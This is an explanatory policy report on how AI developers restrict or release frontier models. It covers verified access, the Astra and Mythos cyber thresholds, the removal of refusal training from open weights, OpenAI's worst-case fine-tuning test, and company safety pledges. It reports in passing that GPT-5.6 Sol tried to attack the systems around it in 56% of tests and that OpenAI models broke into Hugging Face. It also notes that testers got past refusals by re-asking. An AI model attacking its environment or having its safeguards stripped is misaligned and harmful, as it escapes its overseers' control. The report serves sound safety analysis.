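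Under verified access, anyone can apply, and the developer approves those who meet its criteria instead of choosing whom to invite. The developer might check an applicant's identity, employer and purpose, then relax some of the classifiers for that account. OpenAI offers access for defensive security work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Verified access is probably the best available way to help a virologist whose request is identical to an attacker's.

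Companies also make mistakes when they vet applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten of them intend harm. If the company rejects nine of those ten but also one in five honest applicants, it admits about 8,000 honest professionals and one attacker, who now faces fewer safeguards. The roughly 2,000 honest people left with the ordinary product are likely to include students, freelancers and people in countries where the company can't easily check documents. An approved person can also turn dishonest later or have a password stolen, so the company still has to monitor the accounts.

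Releasing the model to the general public with safeguards makes it available to defenders who would not have been invited to a limited release, and to everyone else who has a harmless use for it. The company learns from far more users than it could recruit as testers, and because the weights stay on its servers, it can tighten a classifier or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. But it relies on safeguards that expert testers have repeatedly broken and that also block some legitimate work.

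The most open option is to publish the weights. People can then run the model without sending anyone their data, study how it works, adapt it and keep using it even if the developer goes out of business. Other companies and countries become less dependent on a few American firms. The main argument against publishing the weights is that it can't be undone. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability a month later can't recall the copies or see what people are doing with them.

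A company can sell a restricted version of a model to the public and give verified professionals a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It is therefore more useful to ask which abilities a company has released, and to whom, than whether it has released the model.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at staged deployment, which means releasing a model to a small group or in a limited form first and widening access after further checks. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version. It said it feared people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

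OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2, making each one available to everyone, and it could not withdraw a version once it was public. By August, two computer science graduates had trained and published a model as large as the one OpenAI was withholding. The delay gave researchers some time to study the risks, but it could not keep similar models from becoming available for long. GPT-2 also turned out to be much less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, which made it easy for critics to dismiss later warnings as publicity.

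Anthropic also held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the new technology was, chief executive Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive security work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. In June, Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos 5, but released Fable 5 to the public.

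Both companies wanted to give others time to prepare, but for different kinds of harm. Software makers can repair a flaw once they learn of it, so giving defenders early access makes much more sense for hacking than it did for fake news. No similar fix could protect readers from fake news, so it was never clear what anyone should do with the months before the full GPT-2 came out. Early access would make less sense for biological weapons than for hacking, because developing a defence such as a new vaccine can take much longer than patching software.

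### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High, according to its notice. In response, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and began monitoring all use of the model with tools.

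Acting on "cannot rule out" is sensible when a test is hard to interpret. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have kept running a possibly Critical model with protections meant for a weaker one. If the model was not Critical, the precaution only slowed work for a few weeks.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But the model might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

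Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. When the browser opened a file that Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. These results are impressive, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether Astra met the threshold, and it chose the cautious interpretation.

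OpenAI could release a model with Critical status only if it showed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, both from malicious users and from the model acting on its own. On the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring were there to catch some of the rest. OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack the systems around them when given very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

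The framework gives no number for "sufficiently", so outsiders can see that Astra improved but not how much improvement was required. The threshold had remained theoretical until it was applied to Astra, according to *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

OpenAI planned to release the model soon, but to give only a small group of testers its most advanced hacking abilities at first and then extend them to security professionals through Daybreak Blue. It released the model later in September as GPT-6 Astra. The company warned that its safeguards could interrupt long-running tasks and work that seems unrelated to security.

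### Google's thirteen days

On 30 September 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but gave it only to a very limited group of testers working on cyber defence, according to Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*. Google limited access because of safety concerns, according to the headline of AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It would widen access once it was satisfied the model was robust enough. Paying API customers and subscribers to AI Ultra, one of Google's paid plans, were next in line, but there was no date for a general launch, as Kanchwala reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*.

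On 13 October, after a 13-day wait, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google called the model "available for everyone", but in the Gemini app and Google Search it went to Pro and Ultra subscribers, according to Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*.

Google may have done most of its testing before the announcement, so a short delay isn't necessarily careless. But a promise to wait until a model is "robust" is useful to outsiders only if they know which test the model has to pass. Otherwise they can't tell whether the company found and fixed a problem in 13 days or had planned to launch on that date all along.

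### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

In an essay published on 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced several delays. The six-week delay does not apply to a finished model, although many readers thought Anthropic had postponed one.

Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who wrote that the company wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

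The company had separately paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models because the classifiers that detect misuse were not yet good enough for them. The pause delayed some launches, has no fixed length, and ends when the classifiers improve. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei on the paused releases and the limits on internal use, but its opening describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing the latest model. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) also refers to a release in its headline, but the article describes a delay in training. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026)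 and Constantin distinguish the training delay from the paused releases.

Postponing training and pausing a release protect against different risks. Nobody can steal or misuse a model that doesn't exist yet, so postponing training gives Anthropic time to build better protection for the future weights, but it doesn't affect the risks from models the company already has. Pausing a release keeps a finished model away from malicious customers, but thieves can still try to steal it and employees can still use it to develop its successor.

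Anthropic is trying a partial solution to the last problem. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei suggests the law should eventually require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, according to Nolan.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Critics object that the delay may be too short to matter and is hard to verify. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished training one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway.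 Amodei's public statement makes outright deception risky, since an employee could expose it, but outsiders can't see what the schedule would have been without the delay.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar point to Fortune (2026) in September. He called temporary slowdowns a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies.

### What holding back achieved

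The clearest benefit of a restricted period is that people can repair flaws before attackers find them. OpenAI was reporting the two unknown V8 flaws to the software's maintainers before it released Astra. Mythos Preview found far more flaws, but over 99% of them were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model in April. People have to confirm each report, write a repair and get users to install it, and a faster model doesn't speed up all of those steps. A restricted period of several months can therefore do much more good than one of 13 days, even if the model finds most of the flaws in the first week.

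How long the restricted period remains useful depends on competitors. If one releases a similar model without restrictions, software makers lose whatever time they had left to finish their repairs. About four months passed between the restricted release of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's first warning about Astra. The companies used different tests, so this doesn't show whether Astra had caught up by then, or even earlier. But it fits Amodei's estimate that American rivals are a few months apart. He also estimates that the best Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind.

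Restricted access has also failed, as when data-labelling contractors got into Mythos Preview the month Anthropic announced it. The company could cut them off, which it could not have done with a published model. But the contractors got in through a supplier's platform, not through one of the chosen partners. Limiting a model to a few approved users doesn't protect it if other people can reach the same systems.

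The people left without access often had the most legitimate need for it. Professional biologists couldn't use Fable 5 for their research, and independent security researchers had to use a product that interrupted them while large companies used Mythos. OpenAI expected to cause defenders more trouble at Astra's launch than it eventually intends to. Companies did not choose all of these exclusions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models.

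Restrictions on access are easier to accept when they have a purpose and an end. A hospital that can't use a model for three months while software makers patch their products benefits from the delay, because it runs that software. A biologist waiting for a verification programme with no opening date benefits much less, especially if someone planning an attack can find a model with weaker safeguards elsewhere.

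## What remains of a safeguard when the weights are public?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the classifiers, monitoring and account bans that run on its own servers, and it can't take the model back. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version of that model, but nobody would have to install it.

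Only refusal training and the effects of data filtering stay in the weights.

### How long the built-in safeguards last

Retraining a model to stop refusing takes minutes and a few dozen examples, according to a UK AI Security Institute finding cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

Retraining the largest open models takes expensive hardware and some expertise, but one capable team can remove the refusals and upload the result for everyone else. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, wrote with the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual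 images of children.

Often a user doesn't need to remove the safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused in ten tasks that stated no malicious purpose and involved turning software flaws into working attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but that testers got past the refusals by asking again.

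The effects of filtering the training data last longer, as O'Brien and colleagues' retraining experiments showed, but only if the filter removes enough. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. The model was still no worse at biology than expected when compared with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Halving the text on a subject still leaves a model plenty to learn from, so this result is weak evidence against stricter filters.

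### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused harmful requests, which is of little use if an attacker can retrain the model. OpenAI's test, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

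The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. They then trained one version further in biology, with a web browser, and another in hacking. They trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

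They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold in both biology and cybersecurity.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss was generally the best of the open models, but not by much. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1.

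Retraining made hardly any difference to the model's hacking performance. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, and its failures mostly had general causes, such as mismanaging its time or giving up on a promising approach. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over other open models, because the researchers didn't retrain those models. But they may also have underestimated what gpt-oss can do, because they used fairly simple tools and didn't put back the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

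The result probably still describes gpt-oss reasonably well, although better tools may now get more out of the same weights, but it no longer describes open models in general. In August 2025, every model the team had evaluated was well below High in cybersecurity. By December, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). On a capture-the-flag test, GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Open models followed within months. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

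Other developers have taken up the method. Thinking Machines, an American company, trained its open-weight model Inkling to comply with harmful requests. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the altered model gave no new help with weapons or hacking compared with existing open models. However, the paper describes only the first half of OpenAI's procedure, without the extra training in dangerous subjects.

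A test against existing open models also gets easier to pass each time somebody publishes a stronger one. If ten developers in turn publish a model 3% more capable than the best available, each adds little, but the last model is about a third more capable than the one they started from. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and advised developers to consider the total risk as well as the added risk.

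### How far behind are open models?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models. Raschka (2026) measured this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched Kimi's score on a general index of ability. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap appears to be longer in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the gap didn't necessarily widen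 between July and October.

The measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of about four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on a software test that CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. I would therefore treat three months as a low estimate. Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

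A company can keep an ability away from attackers only until someone else publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Suppose a company trains a model that can break into hospital networks and gives it only to vetted defenders. Six months later, another developer releases the weights of a model that can do the same. Anyone the first company turned away can now download the second model, so the first company gains little by keeping its restrictions for another year. If it spent four of the six months deciding whom to admit, the defenders had only two months to prepare.

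OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* in August 2026 that the company had begun limiting its models' hacking abilities to trusted defenders earlier that year, and that other companies had since published models only a few months behind. Attackers who switch to an open model may also save money. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with comparable Claude models.

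Uren (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the progress of open models has largely settled the argument over restricting Anthropic's Mythos. His June conclusion was premature, because in August Epoch AI still found no open model as good at hacking as Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol. The restrictions were still giving defenders time to repair their systems, though nobody could say how much.

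### The case for publishing weights and the case against

Supporters of open models want more people to have a say in how AI works. Thinking Machines argues that people who know a job should be able to shape the models they use for it, and that otherwise a few laboratories will hold all the expertise. It adds that researchers needed direct access to open weights to discover how shallow refusal training is. Tse and colleagues point out that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims and help smaller companies compete.

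Some users have no commercial alternative. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava leaves where there is no signal.

Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company hosts open models, so he has a commercial interest in this position, as Brockman does in the opposing one.

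Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls Delangue's argument overstated. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The UK AI Security Institute recognises the benefits of open models but warns that publishing one with strong hacking abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may also find weaknesses in closed models by testing similar open ones, where the provider is less likely to notice them.

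*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that restricting open weights does not address the underlying weakness. Researchers have also removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers retrain through its API. This is a valid concern about retraining services, but a company that runs one can monitor how customers use the altered model and revoke their access.

The Hugging Face case shows that a false positive can leave a defender without help during an attack. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was useful despite being months behind them. Brockman advises organisations to get approved for OpenAI's less restricted security model before they need it, which works for those that plan ahead.

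Hardly anyone objects to publishing a model that recognises cassava disease. The dispute is mostly about the few open models close to the frontier, and Tse and colleagues limit their proposals to these. Developers could get much of the outside scrutiny that publication brings by giving only vetted researchers access to the weights, but that wouldn't help a company that wants to run the model on its own computers or stop depending on a single supplier.

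### What open developers still do

Some developers forbid certain uses in the licence. This may influence companies with lawyers, but it won't stop criminals. Tse and colleagues note that the restrictions also tend to get lost when somebody alters a model and uploads the new version. Other developers choose licences that let people use and alter a model for almost any purpose. For example, Inkling has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to Willison (2026) in *Inkling*, and GLM-5.3 has an MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

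Developers can also publish a companion classifier to run alongside an open model. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of gpt-oss models retrained to check content against a written policy. Someone running an open model on their own computer can leave the classifier out. But if a shop builds its customer service bot on an open model and runs the classifier on its own server, the shop's customers can't switch the classifier off.

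A developer has the most control before it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after retraining it, and therefore setting lower danger thresholds than for a closed model. The developer should restrict access or widen it in stages if the risk is tolerable only with precautions, and suspend the release if the risk is unacceptable. Thinking Machines suggests an intermediate stage in which customers retrain a model on the company's servers without receiving the weights.

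On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai wrote in its documentation, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". The company must have expected some improvement, since it had specifically trained the model to find flaws, according to Axios.

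On the day of the announcement, Z.ai also disclosed that its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Two weeks is very little time for volunteers to fix that many. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public, and it published them after the tests.

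## What have companies promised, and have they kept their promises?

Few of the promises AI companies have made about safeguards are as easy to check as Z.ai's promise to withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which anyone could check by looking for the files. A company that has promised to guard its weights may be doing so, but outsiders see only what it chooses to publish.

### What the companies signed

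Companies have made six main joint promises since 2023. Governments brokered or hosted four of them. The elections accord came out of the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of politicians and officials. Two non-profits organised the pledge against child sexual abuse material: Thorn, which works to protect children from sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which promotes responsible technology.

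| Date | Promise | Companies that signed | What they promised | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to July 2024 | White House commitments | 16, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Test models for misuse, protect unreleased weights, reward outside reports of flaws, mark AI-made images and sound, publish reports on new models | Nobody |
| February 2024 | Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections | 20 at the launch, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X | Try to detect and limit deceptive AI-made content about elections | Nobody |
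| April 2024 | Safety by Design | 10 at the launch, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI | Keep child sexual abuse material out of training data and test whether models can produce it | The companies report on themselves |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 16, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 and hold back any model whose risks exceed its thresholds | Anyone can see whether a framework exists, but each company judges whether it has followed its own |
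| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Set up internal controls, a team to run them, an outside audit and a board committee | An auditor the company appoints |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and several smaller companies | Disclose what models can do and their known risks, be able to shut models down, share warnings about serious incidents | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |

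The White House changed which models companies' voluntary commitments covered between July and September 2023, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In July, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best models then available from any company, such as GPT-4. A company that stayed behind the leaders could have kept releasing models without having promised to test or report on any of them. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signer's own best. The new scope covers companies behind the leaders, but it leaves out a smaller, less powerful model that a company releases later, even if it is easier to misuse.

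Two of the eight promises in the elections accord begin with the word "seeking". Companies promised only to seek to detect the spread of deceptive content and to deal with it, so a company that tried to detect fakes and missed most of them would still have kept its word. The Safety by Design pledge is more concrete, because anyone able to examine a set of training images could determine whether it contains illegal material, but outsiders rarely get that access.

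The Seoul commitments contain the strongest promise of the six. The signers agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds in their own frameworks. They also agreed to publish those frameworks before the February 2025 summit in Paris. Anyone could check whether a company met that deadline, but it is much harder to check whether a company has held back a model when it should have, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

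### The two promises of autumn 2026

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the four points of the one-page accord. Companies should have controls that track what their models can do in sensitive areas such as biology and that stop the models from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run these controls, an external auditor should verify that they work, and an independent board committee should oversee the team and read the auditor's reports. The six companies had already adopted several of these practices.

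Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Each company chooses its own auditor. The signers' representatives are to meet regularly to work out standards, so the auditors had no agreed standard when the accord was signed. Neither Deutscher nor Duball mentions any duty to publish the audit results, so a company could do everything in the accord without giving the public a way to check that it had complied. Basu reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both described the accord as a start.

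Six weeks later, governments and companies signed a longer document, the Paris Call, in France. The published lists of signers differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society signers, and notes that others may still join. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which had all signed the White House accord, appear on neither list.

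In the Canadian copy, the signers agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy adds the word "verification".

The Paris Call goes further than the White House accord in some places. Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, a promise that would have covered the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. All the signers agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of them. They also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, although this adds little in countries without such standards.

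The promise about outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let an outsider test its models could argue that refusing is its existing practice. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that safeguards will be removed from open-weight models and the importance of addressing it. On shared incident reporting, the signers recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and none of these promises has a deadline.

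### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The most thorough check of a joint promise so far covers the 2023 White House commitments. Wang and colleagues used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions, and asked all 30 about each of the 16 signers. A company got a point for a question if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had taken the step described. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports, so each company controlled the evidence about itself.

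The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only in July 2024, about five months before the cut-off, while the others had had at least 15 months.

Two of the paper's authors separately scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but two people assigning points by coin flip would agree about 50% of the time. On average, the scorers initially disagreed on about seven of each company's 30 points. OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic therefore means very little, but its lead over Apple is far too large to come from scoring disagreements.

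The averages for the eight commitments differ even more than one would expect from the companies' totals.

| Commitment | Average score | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and sound | 92% | Half the companies got full marks because they made no such models |
| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
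| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every kind of risk on the White House's list |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
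| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Companies did best on promises to do what they would have done anyway. Every company described its model's abilities, for example, which also helps advertise the model. The 92% score for marking images and sound is high partly because eight companies made no models of that kind and automatically received all four points. Leaving those points out would lower the overall average from 53% to about 50%.

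The six companies with the highest scores were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced models. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Wang and colleagues also found that the seven companies that signed first did better than those that signed later. These are nearly the same finding, because the first seven signers were the forum's six members and Inflection, which scored 37%. Forum membership was itself worth up to two points, because the researchers accepted it as evidence that a company shared information about risks. Two points account for about seven percentage points of the gap between members and non-members. The members are also mostly large companies that publish a great deal, which probably explains much of the rest.

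### From a promise to a score

The commitment on weights shows how the scoring works. In its title, companies promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights. Any spending would satisfy that, but the text below it is more specific. A company should limit access to people whose job requires it, set up a strong programme to detect insider threats, and store and use the weights in an appropriately secure environment. Wang and colleagues turned each of these requirements into a question.

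Anthropic scored two out of three, or 67%, for the commitment. It got the point for a secure environment because it had published a policy with controls aimed at protecting weights, including some that require two people to act together. It got the point for insider threats because the same policy mentioned an insider risk programme. It did not get the point for limiting access because, although the policy discussed tools for managing access, the scorers found no specific statement that Anthropic restricted access to the weights. A more generous scorer might have accepted the two-person controls as a limit on access and given full marks.

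Amazon got one point, for describing how it protects weights on its cloud service. For insider threats, the researchers found no evidence specific to Nova, Amazon's most important model at the time. Amazon may well have a company-wide programme that covers Nova, but the researchers were looking for public evidence about the model.

OpenAI and Microsoft also scored two out of three, and Google scored one. Together, the five companies earned eight of the 48 points available to all 16, which gives the average of 17%. The paper also reports an average of 22.9%, because one of its charts shows Palantir with all three points, although the text lists it among the eleven companies with none.

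Some of the eleven zeros may be poor measures of how carefully a company protects its weights. Wang and colleagues write that the commitment makes little sense for signers that hardly develop models of their own. The average would have been higher if the researchers had made the same allowance for these signers as they did for companies without image or sound models. The evidence also stops at the end of 2024. Anthropic has since published much more about how it protects its weights, and Google has published the security levels it recommends for different models.

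### Does silence mean a broken promise?

These scores can understate what a company has done, because work it has not disclosed scores zero. Publishing the details of an insider threat programme could help a dishonest employee evade it. Apart from the commitment on public reports, the companies never promised to publish what they had done.

Wang and colleagues accept that a company might keep a promise without showing evidence of it. But they argue that it is fair to judge the companies by what they disclose, because the companies made these promises with a lot of publicity and have said that they support transparency. They also point out that at least one company earned each of the three points for weight security. If Anthropic can mention that it has an insider risk programme without putting its weights at risk, other companies probably can too.

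This is a good argument for asking companies to publish more, but the scores still don't measure compliance. A score of 53% means the researchers found public evidence for about half of what the companies had promised. The companies may have done more than the scores suggest, but they may also have done less, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when a company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

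An earlier check let the companies describe work they hadn't published. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signers what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report problems and reporting to the public. Their own results largely agree with hers. The companies' answers were brief, but the similar pattern suggests that unpublished work doesn't explain all the low scores.

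Companies also interpret their promises in ways that suit them. Meta claimed to have fulfilled the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models. The researchers counted this as public reporting, because the commitment was about telling other companies and governments things they couldn't already read. Salesforce pointed to its program for rewarding people who report flaws, but didn't say that the program covered its AI systems. The White House had not appointed anyone to overrule such interpretations.

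Even a perfect score would not show that the promise had changed anything, because companies were already testing models and paying for reports of flaws before July 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that each signer publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what it did about each part and what it would have done anyway. They also recommend giving different duties to different kinds of company. The White House did some of this in 2024, when it obtained separate promises against sexual images made without consent. Meta and Microsoft had different duties, reflecting the platforms they run.

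### The 2026 safety index

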